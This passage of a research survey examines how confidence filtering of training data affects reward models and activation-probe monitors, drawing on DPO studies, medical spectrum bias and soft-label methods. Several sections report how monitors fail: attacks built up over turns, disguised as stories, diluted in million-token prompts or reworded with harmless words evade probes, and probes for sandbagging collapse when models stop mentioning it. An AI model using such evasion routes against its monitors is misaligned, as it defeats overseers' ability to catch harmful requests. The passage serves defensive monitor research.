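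Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, make a theoretical case for clear preferences. They study regret, the true reward lost by choosing the answer with the highest estimated score instead of the best answer. If $\varepsilon$ is the squared error of the estimated scores and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how clear people's preferences are, they prove that

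$$\text{regret} \leq c\,\varepsilon^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$$

for some constant $c$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the constant ignored, the bound is 0.22 when nothing guarantees clear preferences, 0.10 when $\alpha = 0.5$, and close to 0.01 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. If the best answer leads by a wide margin, a small scoring error rarely puts another answer first.

However, $\alpha$ describes the questions on which the model has to choose, while filtering changes only the training data. If users keep asking questions without a clear best answer, dropping such questions from training doesn't improve the bound. The theory does suggest that mistakes matter little when the choice is close, since the wrong answer is nearly as good. That's reassuring when everyone is nearly indifferent, but less so when two groups strongly prefer different answers and their preferences cancel out in the average.

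Luo and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they replaced the true preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training comparisons with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret on unaltered test data rose with the share replaced, which shows that corrupting clear labels does harm. The simulation doesn't show what filtering out close comparisons would do, because the altered comparisons weren't close and the researchers never removed them.

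### Large margins in preference training

Most recent studies of margins use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss, but scores each answer with an implicit reward, which is a constant times the logarithm of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed since training began. These studies test how pair selection affects the finished language model, so they provide only indirect evidence about reward models.

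Deng and colleagues selected the tenth of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs, with the largest margins according to both an external reward model and the implicit reward of a small DPO-trained model. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions on which an automated judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, Llama-3-8B won 19.5% of comparisons after training on this tenth. It won 17.3% after training on all the data and 12.3% after training on a random tenth. (These win rates correct for the length of the answers.)

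The results depended heavily on how the margin was measured. In a test on summaries with 2,000 training pairs, choosing the pairs with the largest margins by the external model gave a win rate of 66%. Choosing them by the implicit reward gave 31%, worse than the 47% for random pairs, and combining the two measures gave 83%. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that the two kinds of margin often contradict each other on the same pair, so a pair that looks clear by one measure can be doubtful by the other.

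In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed pairs with a high loss under models trained on other parts of the data. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 9 to 16 points higher than with ordinary DPO. To test whether these difficult pairs were mislabelled, they reversed the labels of the most difficult 40%, but this didn't help.

Reversing labels wouldn't help with evenly contested pairs either, because neither label is better than the other. In a second experiment, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. A larger model can learn distinctions that a smaller one misses, but model size doesn't affect how much people disagree about a pair. So at least some of the pairs that hurt the smaller model were probably hard for it rather than contested.

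The loss function may also cause part of the harm. Pang and colleagues trained models with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three bands of rating difference, and performance on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the differences shrank. When two answers are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both. The researchers then used DPO on the pairs with large differences and trained the model to imitate the preferred answers from the pairs with small differences. This worked better than ordinary DPO, so the pairs with small differences still contained useful text. But imitation ignores the rejected answers, so this result doesn't show that the comparisons, which a reward model needs, were informative.

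The widest margin between chosen and rejected answers isn't always the best one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generated 200 answers per prompt and compared different ways of pairing them. Small margins worked poorly, but rejected answers about two standard deviations below the average score worked better than the lowest-scoring ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did about 3 points better with these pairs than with the usual method. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) argues theoretically that large, consistent margins speed up training, which is a separate matter from what the model ends up learning.

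### When small margins work better

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend the opposite selection. They kept the 10% of each dataset with the smallest implicit reward gap and, unlike most of the studies above, trained reward models on it. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives a higher score to the answer marked as better.

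On all four datasets, reward models trained on the small-gap tenth scored higher overall than those trained on a random tenth. They scored higher than models trained on the full data on one dataset and slightly lower on the other three. On the benchmark's harder chat comparisons, they scored higher than the full-data models on three of the four datasets, with 78% against 69% on Skywork. On reasoning, they scored lower on all four, with 61% against 84% on Skywork. Close pairs seem to help with fine distinctions between chat replies but to be a poor substitute for broad data on reasoning. Every item in the benchmark has a designated winner, so even its difficult comparisons have a clear answer.

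These results are hard to reconcile with those of Deng and colleagues. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, so their selection starts with pairs on which the selecting model disagrees with the label. When Deng and colleagues trained on the UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit margins, the win rate was 37%, compared with 83% for random pairs. Qi and colleagues also trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, but their selection did slightly better than random pairs. They selected pairs with a stronger model, trained a different model and kept more pairs, but neither study shows which of these differences matters.

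### What the win rates leave out

DeepResearch RewardBench is a filtered test set, whereas AlpacaEval 2 usually averages its score over all questions, so the judge's verdict on a contested question counts as much as its verdict on a clear one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how an automated judge with a similar role, from the Arena-Hard benchmark, handles disagreement. On MultiPref, it declared a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. It declared a winner in only 42.6% of pairs that most annotators had called a tie, so it could detect answers of similar quality but not disagreement between annotators.

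When one answer complied with a contested request and the other refused, the judge also favoured the complying answer, which won 68% of the time and lost 18%. The researchers then used one of their models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, another benchmark with an automated judge. In six of these, the request was ambiguous and one model asked for clarification. That reply lost in five of the six. The best reply to the request to list every machine on a company's network may be to ask what the list is for, but a reward model that learned to favour such replies would probably score worse on this kind of test.

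## How monitors perform on borderline cases

Developers usually test a monitor on requests that someone could label with confidence, but in use it also has to score ambiguous ones. McKenzie and colleagues give the fullest account of such a monitor, describing both their filter and the mistakes that remained. Their probe detects high-stakes conversations from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B.

To create the training messages, GPT-4o first invented pairs of situations, such as a chemical plant that dumps untreated waste into the sea and a school composting project that students have lost interest in. For each situation, it wrote a message that someone might send to a chatbot, in a given tone, length, language and style. It then graded the stakes of each message, and the researchers applied the filter described earlier, dropping messages graded 4 to 7 out of 10 or graded with low confidence.

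The researchers tested the probe on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes, social media posts about mental health, and prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4o labelled these texts too, and they again dropped the doubtful ones.

The probe's AUROC averaged 0.916 across the six datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on new messages written by GPT-4o. Medium-sized language models that read the whole conversation did about as well, but used roughly a million times as much compute. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, however, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. Borderline cases can't explain these misses, because the filter had removed them. GPT-4o had graded every high-stakes conversation that the probe missed at 8 or higher.

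### Misfires on single words

The researchers also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". Jokes sometimes lowered the scores of high-stakes prompts, and so did ethical language, as in prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". A request for instructions on harassing people could score lower if it came after a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. In another prompt, the word "jammer" pointed to high stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes.

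Most of these prompts have clear labels, so they are discordant cases rather than borderline ones. The training data probably contained few such prompts, since a classifier that uses only word counts labels 88.9% of it correctly. The probe did much better than a word-count classifier on the six test datasets, so it had learned more than vocabulary. But it apparently hadn't learned to ignore vocabulary when the rest of the message contradicts it.

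The filter may have made this worse. If GPT-4o was more confident about messages whose vocabulary matched their stakes, the filter would have kept a larger share of them, as in the worked example with harmful purpose and alarming words. McKenzie and colleagues did not train a second probe on the unfiltered messages, so their results don't show how much the filter contributed.

### Datasets on which people disagree

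McKenzie and colleagues report that the probe does worse on conceptually ambiguous datasets, where annotators also agree less. Their own figures support this only weakly. Two of them labelled each text in a small sample from each test dataset. On Aya Redteaming, which contains many culturally specific prompts, they agreed on whether the stakes were high or low in 58% of cases (±21 percentage points), while random labelling would give 50% agreement. Yet the probe's AUROC on this dataset was 0.90, close to its average, and only one of the language models it was compared with did better.

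On the mental health posts, the two people agreed on 85% of cases, but the probe did worse than almost all the language models. It often raised false alarms on short remarks without context, such as "What's the schedule?" On ToolACE, a set of conversations in which a model uses software tools, the probe missed cases where the stakes depended on the setting. Looking up a share price is routine for most people but can be high-stakes for an assistant that supplies a financial company with live trading data.

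Annotators hardly agreed on the Aya texts, even though these texts had already passed the filter, so GPT-4o had been confident about them. A filter based on a judge's confidence removes the texts the judge is unsure about, which may not be the ones people disagree about.

It also makes the AUROC of 0.90 harder to interpret, because GPT-4o supplied the labels treated as correct. The annotators' labels matched GPT-4o's in 75% of the Aya cases. The two best classifiers on that dataset were the probe and a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations the probe uses. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judgements of stakes on this dataset may vary between language models. If so, the result may show that Llama and GPT-4o classify these prompts similarly, without being strong evidence that either classifies them correctly.

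### Which cases get a second check

McKenzie and colleagues also tested a two-stage monitor. The probe scores every conversation, and a language model then rescores the ones closest to the median score. The final score for these conversations is the average of the two scores. The researchers used the median rather than a probability of 0.5 because the probe was poorly calibrated and tended to underestimate the stakes.

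The probe was trained on no messages with middling stakes, so its training didn't determine how it should score them. The test data had none either, so the conversations near the median were ones that GPT-4o had rated as clearly high or low stakes but the probe had not.

For these conversations, a middling score was a useful sign that the probe might be wrong. Sending the middle of the ranking to the language model worked more consistently than sending the top or the bottom. When a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B checked the middle 40% of conversations, the two-stage monitor did as well as Llama judging every conversation without the probe. Adding a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B also improved the result, even though that model was worse than the probe. No combination beat the strongest language model working alone.

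Nobody has tested whether truly ambiguous conversations would also score near the median. Some might get extreme scores, as the average unmarked sentence did in two of the 24 combinations Hai and Li studied. Conversations with extreme scores would never reach the second stage.

The median score would also fall in a different place in real traffic. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly between the two classes. Suppose instead that only 1,000 conversations in a million are high-stakes. If the scores in each class are bell-shaped with equal spread and the AUROC is 0.916, the tenth of conversations with scores nearest the median would include only about 15 of those 1,000, while the highest-scoring tenth would include about 750. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend the median rule for a deployed system.

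Kramár and colleagues use a rule better suited to rare attacks. They use validation data to choose two thresholds for the probe's score. Prompts that score below the lower threshold count as harmless, those above the upper one count as attacks, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually raised the error, so Flash was not always more accurate than the probe.

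### How medical tests look better on clear cases

A medical test looks more accurate when researchers try it only on people who are plainly ill or plainly healthy. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described this problem in 1978, and it became known as spectrum bias. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) summarise the argument that a study can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease.

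Many diagnoses divide a continuous quantity at a cut-off. A person has diabetes, for instance, if their fasting blood glucose is at least 7.0 millimoles per litre. Every measurement has some error, but a small error changes the diagnosis only for people near the cut-off, so a study with few such people will find few mistakes. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either definitely pregnant or accompanying someone who is. The test would do worse in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

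Dropping borderline conversations from a test set also makes a monitor look more accurate. Suppose the true stakes of conversations are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those above 5.5 count as high. A monitor estimates the stakes with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1.5. It classifies 88% of all conversations correctly. If researchers drop every conversation with true stakes between 4 and 7, it classifies 96% of the rest correctly, but it is right on only 68% of the dropped ones. The monitor is the same in both tests, so this problem is separate from any damage that filtering does in training.

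Usher-Smith and colleagues show how such a difference could affect a doctor's decisions. In their invented example, one study tests 40 hospital patients with a bacterial infection and 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic. The test detects 97% of the infections and correctly gives a negative result for 97% of the others. In a second study, in the general population, those figures are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients with a cough or sore throat have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the first study's figures, but 50% based on the second's.

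Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured the effect in 184 studies of 218 tests. For each test, they compared studies that had a particular design flaw with studies that didn't. They measured performance by the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, they found that studies which recruited patients and healthy controls separately overestimated this ratio about threefold. If a test detects 80% of cases and clears 80% of healthy people, its odds ratio is 16. Tripling that would make both figures look like 87%.

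This error is substantial but much smaller than in the invented example, where the two odds ratios differ by a factor of about 35. The effect also varies between tests. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence that separate recruitment and the severity of disease affect accuracy, with stronger effects on the share of cases detected than on the share of healthy people cleared. But *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) found that overall accuracy hardly changed when four studies with separate control groups were excluded. This is weak evidence that the design made no difference, because only five studies remained and the estimated detection rate of 80% had an uncertainty range of 59% to 92%.

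Research on police officers who assess whether drivers have taken drugs offers a closer parallel to a confidence filter. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reviews three studies, two of which included only people whom police had already arrested for impaired driving. One of those two also required the impairment to be apparent in a brief examination. In the third study, volunteers received known doses in a laboratory, and the officers were less accurate at the lower dose of every drug tested at more than one dose.

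A filtered test set for a monitor resembles these designs because it leaves out the middle of the range and starts with cases whose status is known. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, notes that a doctor instead starts with patients whose status is unknown. A monitor in use also starts with unknown cases. The threefold figure may not apply to monitors, however, because nobody has made the same comparison across studies of probes.

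### Performance without the usual cues

Several recent studies remove the cues that make a case clear and measure how much a probe's performance falls. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) examines probes for three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task), sycophancy and bias. In some conversations, the system prompt or the model's written reasoning reveals the behaviour. When the researchers removed those passages from the probe's input, its AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

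They also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC fell from 0.74 in the original tests to 0.58 for bias, and from 0.89 to 0.51 for sandbagging. The probe may have learned to detect talk about sandbagging, or the models may represent sandbagging differently when they don't talk about it. Training a new probe on these models would help to distinguish between these explanations, as Jayabahu's second probe did for the secret bit.

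*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports an even larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed highly predictive words. This is far below the chance level of 0.5, which means the probes scored most harmless requests as more malicious than most malicious ones. Either something left in the text or something introduced by the removal caused this reversal. The result is strong evidence that the probes depended on the removed words, but it is a poor estimate of how they would handle a malicious request naturally written in mild language.

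In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) replaced only the harmful part of each request, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had flagged 99.5% of the original requests in one dataset, but it classified only 20.6% of the harmless versions correctly and flagged the rest. When the researchers rephrased the harmless versions so that they no longer sounded like the original requests, its accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had evidently learned how harmful requests are typically phrased as well as what they ask for. Its training data came from one harmless collection and one harmful one, so any difference in style between them would have helped it tell the two apart.

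Probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested may have a similar weakness. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that these probes respond overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts.

These studies show that excellent results on clear cases can depend on cues that borderline cases lack. But none of them compares a probe trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data. They change the cues in the text, whereas a confidence filter changes which texts the probe learns from.

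Hai and Li provide a way to calculate what happens when only some texts contain a cue. Their probes for demographic groups, which were almost perfect on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.75 on collections closer to natural text, where most sentences have no marker. If a share $\alpha$ of the texts have a marker, and the two marked classes lie $s$ standard deviations apart, the highest possible AUROC in their model is

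$$\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}.$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The three terms cover pairs in which both texts have a marker, only one does, or neither does. When the classes are far apart, both values of $\Phi$ are close to 1, so the expression approaches $1 - (1-\alpha)^2/2$. This limit is 0.755 for markers in 30% of texts, as worked out earlier, and 0.595 for markers in 10%.

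The formula also shows that a monitor can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly on borderline cases. If a monitor is perfect on the 70% of requests that are clear and no better than chance on the other 30%, which all score somewhere in the middle, its AUROC is $1 - 0.3^2/2$, or 0.955. A developer who adds borderline cases to a test set therefore also has to report the results on them separately.

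### Harmless requests that resemble attacks

Kramár and colleagues report results separately for cases that are easy to confuse. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their tests include harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble them, such as a question about how attackers exploited a software flaw to break into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The table compares the probe they chose for further experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same inputs.

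| Test prompts | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short harmless security requests | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless conversations about security | False alarms | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that a model rewrote as part of a story | Misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |
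| Attacks combined with known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.4% | 8.7% |

The probe raised false alarms about ten times as often on the short security requests as on ordinary ones, even though its training data included requests of this kind. The validation data did not include them, so they influenced the probe's direction but not its threshold. The developers also give this kind of mistake less weight. In the total error they try to minimise, a false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a request that resembles an attack 2.

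Flash had an even larger gap between ordinary requests and security requests, although it had not been fitted to filtered examples, so much of the difficulty seems to come from the requests themselves. The percentages are consistent with sets of only about 149 short requests and 61 conversations, so the differences between the probe and Flash are uncertain. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short requests, so they are discordant cases with reliable labels, unlike the request to scan a company network.

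Clear attacks can also escape a probe when the form of the input changes. A simple linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks. It missed 99.1% of attacks inside prompts of up to about a million tokens, because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones in the average. The probe in the table, which looks for the highest-scoring stretch of about ten tokens, missed only 3.0% of these long-prompt attacks after training on short prompts alone. The averaging probe failed because of its design, and more borderline examples would not have prevented that.

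### Whether borderline cases matter most

People worry about confidence filters partly because they think overseers need the most help with borderline cases. One argument is that clear cases are easy to catch by other means. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy when the training and test requests came from the same collections. If such a simple classifier can catch the blatant requests, a probe is useful mainly for the less obvious ones.

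But such results hold only for clear cases of a familiar kind. Wang and colleagues also trained probes on one collection of harmful requests and tested them on two others, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes were almost perfect on their own collection but flagged at most 44% of the harmful requests in the other two, and in one case none. False-alarm rates were 40% to 80% on harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". An overseer who assumes that something else will handle the clear cases could therefore be wrong about both the harmful and the harmless ones.

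The other argument is that people who want to evade a monitor will make their requests look ambiguous. Results from Kramár and colleagues partly support this. Their probe missed attacks that built up gradually about three times as often as short, direct ones, and attacks inside a story about five times as often. But it missed attacks combined with known jailbreaks less often than it missed plain attacks. Many of those jailbreaks change a prompt in ways that ordinary users never would, which may make the attack easier to detect. An attacker has to hide the purpose of a request without adding new signs of an attack, which the gradual attacks and stories did better.

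An expert who reads the whole exchange can usually recognize an evasive request, such as an attack hidden in a story, as an attack. It looks ambiguous to the monitor because the usual cues are missing. Training on disguised attacks with confident labels would probably help the monitor detect such requests, but training on truly ambiguous examples, such as messages with stakes of 5 out of 10, might not help at all.

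The strongest reason to care less about borderline cases is that a few clear, catastrophic cases may cause most of the harm. Suppose a million requests include 20 clear attempts at something catastrophic, each of which would cause 1,000 units of harm if it succeeded, and 2,000 borderline requests that would cause one unit each. Catching an extra 1% of the clear attempts would then prevent ten times as much harm as catching an extra 1% of the borderline requests, because the clear attempts account for 20,000 units of harm and the borderline requests for 2,000.

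The benefit of improving the monitor, though, depends on how much harm still gets through. If it catches 98% of the clear attempts, the remaining 2% cause 400 units of harm. If it catches half of the borderline requests, the other half cause 1,000 units, so there is more to gain from improving it on borderline requests. At the 8.6% miss rate that Kramár and colleagues measured on short attacks, the missed clear attempts would cause 1,720 units and would again be the larger problem. Their rate comes from a different mix of requests, so developers can't use it to determine which problem is larger in a real system, but it does suggest that they can't yet treat the clear cases as solved.

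A monitor meant to catch only disasters also needs a high threshold, far above the scores at which a request is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, so the highest-scoring harmless requests affect its performance more than the average borderline one. Suppose clear harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives false alarms on 1% of the harmless requests and catches 75% of the harmful ones. If 5% of the harmless requests instead resemble attacks and score 2.5 on average, with the same spread, the false-alarm rate at that threshold rises to 3.8%. To bring it back to 1%, the developer has to raise the threshold to about 3.4, where the monitor catches only 36% of the harmful requests.

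So a filter can hurt even a monitor for blatant attacks if it removes the harmless requests that score highest. Some of these requests will be doubtful, like the network scan, and the developer has to decide how to treat them. Others will be ones any careful reader would call harmless, like the question about the emergency exit. The developer can put those back into the training and validation data without resolving any borderline cases.

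## Ways to learn from uncertain examples

After putting the clear but awkward cases back, a team still has to decide what to do with the doubtful ones. Instead of dropping them, it can train on the share of annotators who chose each label, keep a small sample of the doubtful cases and give them extra weight, collect more labels where the tool's predictions are uncertain, or allow the tool to give no answer.

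### Training on the split between annotators

A soft label replaces the usual 0 or 1 with the share $q$ of annotators who chose "harmful". If $p$ is the probe's estimate, the cross-entropy loss for one example becomes

$$-\big[\,q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\big].$$

Suppose six out of ten annotators call the request to scan a company network harmful, so $q = 0.6$.

| What the team does with the request | Loss at $p = 0.6$ | Loss at $p = 0.99$ | Estimate with the lowest loss |
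|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on the 60–40 split | 0.67 | 1.85 | 0.6 |
| Trains on the majority label | 0.51 | 0.01 | As close to 1 as possible |
| Drops it | None | None | Any |

With the soft label $q = 0.6$, the request changes the direction in proportion to $q - p$, where $p$ is the current estimate. Training on the request therefore raises the estimate when $p$ is below 0.6 and lowers it when $p$ is above. With the majority label, training raises the estimate however high it already is. If the team drops the request, the estimate depends entirely on other examples.

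A developer can also keep the same loss and train on one annotator's vote, drawn at random for each example on each pass through the data. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove that this has the same expected loss as training on the vote shares. They tested both methods on 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. With all the votes, the two methods did equally well, and the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy averaged 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for majority labels. With only five votes per photograph, drawing votes did slightly better than using the shares, probably because five votes give a poor estimate of the true split.

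In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a test on probes. They trained small classifiers on fixed representations from larger models. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators' votes on all three datasets. The distance between them (Kullback–Leibler divergence) fell by 13% for sentence pairs, 16% for politeness judgements and 32% for photographs. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and didn't change significantly on the other two datasets.

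However, the classifiers still weren't good at telling which sentence pairs people disagreed about. The correlation between the classifiers' uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement more than doubled, but only from 0.13 to 0.28. Soft labels may therefore give sensible probabilities on average without reliably identifying the cases people disagree about.

Some of the apparent benefit of soft labels may also come from correcting wrong labels, since collecting more votes can change the majority. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They collected about six new annotations for each image of a handwritten digit, then trained one model on the new majority labels and another on the new soft labels. The soft labels still improved accuracy somewhat, but they helped more with calibration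 on difficult images.

Pavlovic and colleagues also had people relabel artificial digits whose original soft labels came from a model. The label most people chose differed from the model's top label on about a third of the digits. Teams that replace annotators' votes with a judge model's probabilities to save money risk a similar mismatch.

Real votes cost more to collect, so the comparison should count annotators' time. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) reports that asking one person for a set of probabilities gives a better training signal than asking for one label. But it's unclear whether this beats collecting single labels from many people in the same total time. A more elaborate training method is probably not worth the extra effort. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier study in which soft labels and separate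 votes both outperformed more complex ways of handling disagreement.

All these experiments compare soft labels with majority labels, not with dropping the contested examples. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) has the same limitation, but it reports results for the most disputed class, arguments with an unstated part. A model trained on soft labels found 70.6% of them, compared with 60.8% for one trained on majority labels. The training objective also differed, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

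Methods for learning from uncertain examples are mostly untested on activation probes. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) describes probes that detect unsupported answers, where each answer gets one label from a judge model and another from simple rules. The two labels tended to conflict on borderline answers, such as partly supported ones. The researchers propose training on a weighted average of the two labels but leave that for future work.

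### Probes for a judge's uncertainty

When a judge model's verdicts are used as labels, a probe can estimate how likely each verdict is to be correct. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) fits a linear probe to the judge's activation at the last token by minimising the Brier score, the average of $(\hat{y} - y)^2$, where $\hat{y}$ is the estimated probability that the verdict is correct and $y$ is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. If verdicts with similar activations are correct 60% of the time, this loss is lowest at $\hat{y} = 0.6$. The Brier score also limits how much a wrong label can add to the loss. If the estimate is 0.99 and the label is 0, the loss is 0.98, compared with 4.6 under cross-entropy.

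With Llama 70B as the judge, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on human preferences was 4.7 percentage points for the probe and 12.1 when the judge stated its own confidence. The probe needed about a tenth of the computation of methods that ask the judge many times. But on RewardBench, where the judges were usually right, the probe's confidence was too low. Its gap was 6.7 points with Llama 70B and 14.5 with Llama 8B, compared with 4.5 and 3.8 for stated confidence. A team should therefore recheck the probe's calibration when the mix of cases changes.

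A probability of 0.6 from this probe can mean that the judge is often wrong on such questions, or that it always chooses the more popular answer on questions where people split 60–40. The training target is the same in both cases, so the probe can't show whether a better judge would help.

### Smaller reward gaps on contested pairs

For a reward model, a soft label on a 60–40 pair leads to the gap of 0.41 worked out earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues instead kept the single label for each pair and added a margin that depends on estimated disagreement. They had Llama 3 70B choose between the two answers ten times. If it chose the first answer $k$ times, the margin and the loss are

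$$m = \frac{|k-5|}{5}, \qquad -\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\big).$$

A unanimous pair has $m = 1$, so its gap must be 1 larger to reach the same loss as without $m$. A 6–4 pair has $m = 0.2$, and an evenly split pair has $m = 0$, which leaves its loss unchanged. The method therefore widens the gaps on agreed pairs but doesn't directly shrink the gaps on contested ones.

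The correlation with people's estimated preferences rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several good answers and hardly changed on prompts with one correct answer. The test was small, and ten samples from one model also reflect that model's uncertainty, which may be a poor measure of how much people in a population disagree.

Another option is to ask how strongly each annotator prefers an answer. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train reward models on seven levels of preference, with a middle level for answers that are about equal or hard to choose between. The score gap $s$ determines the probability of each level through cut-offs that the model learns. If the middle level lies between $-\zeta$ and $\zeta$, its probability is

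$$\sigma(\zeta - s) - \sigma(-\zeta - s).$$

With $\zeta = 0.5$, the probability of a tie is 0.24 when the two scores are equal and 0.11 when they differ by 2, so training on a tie pulls the scores together. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the ordinary loss, and the average score gap in its errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The smaller gap may be partly an artefact, because the method penalises large cut-offs, which can shrink the whole scale of scores and make every error look less confident.

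Afsharrad and colleagues also tested soft labels with fixed values, such as 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.65 for the weakest preference. Trained on HelpSteer2 with these labels, Llama averaged 12 points lower across RewardBench's categories than with the learned cut-offs, while Zephyr averaged 4 points higher. Fixed values conflate how strongly one person prefers an answer with how many people prefer it. If everyone finds an answer slightly better, the vote is unanimous, but a label of 0.65 implies a 65 to 35 split.

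Ties may be worth keeping even without such a scale. Experiments in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) suggest that mixing in some tied pairs helps a reward model learn.

### Giving the surviving examples more weight

Importance weighting corrects a biased sample by multiplying each kept example's loss by $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is its chance of being kept. An example with loss $L$ then contributes $L/\pi$ with probability $\pi$ and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is $L$, the same as it would be without filtering.

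A hard cut-off on a judge's confidence gives some examples no chance of being kept ($\pi = 0$), and no weight can make up for them. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that the estimated average loss is then too low by exactly the amount the excluded examples would have contributed.

In the earlier example with harmful purpose and alarming vocabulary, suppose the agreement filter drops 250 of 1,000 requests. The fitted probe's true error rate is 12.5%, but the estimate from the kept requests is zero however they are weighted.

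Suppose the team also keeps a random 25 of the 250 doubtful requests and gives each a weight of ten. The probe gets about half of these 25 wrong, and each error counts as ten, so the estimated error rate is correct on average. However, the estimate is noisier, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. By a standard approximation, the 775 kept requests are only as informative about an overall average as 308 unweighted ones. Keeping half of the doubtful requests with weight two would raise this equivalent number to 800, but the team would need to label 125 of them instead of 25.

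The filter dropped these requests because nobody trusted their labels, so someone would have to supply reliable ones. A weight of ten also multiplies the effect of any labelling mistake by ten. George and colleagues describe an easier alternative, which is to keep doubtful examples without their labels. That preserves the original mix of texts, and some methods can learn from the unlabelled examples. But the difference in means uses only labelled examples, so this would not correct its direction.

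Weights can also have little effect on a probe with more dimensions than examples. If some direction separates all the kept examples, logistic regression can bring the loss close to zero whatever the weights are. The weights then affect the probe only through the penalty on $w$ or the point at which training stops. They always affect the difference in means, because they change the class averages.

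### Asking about uncertain cases first

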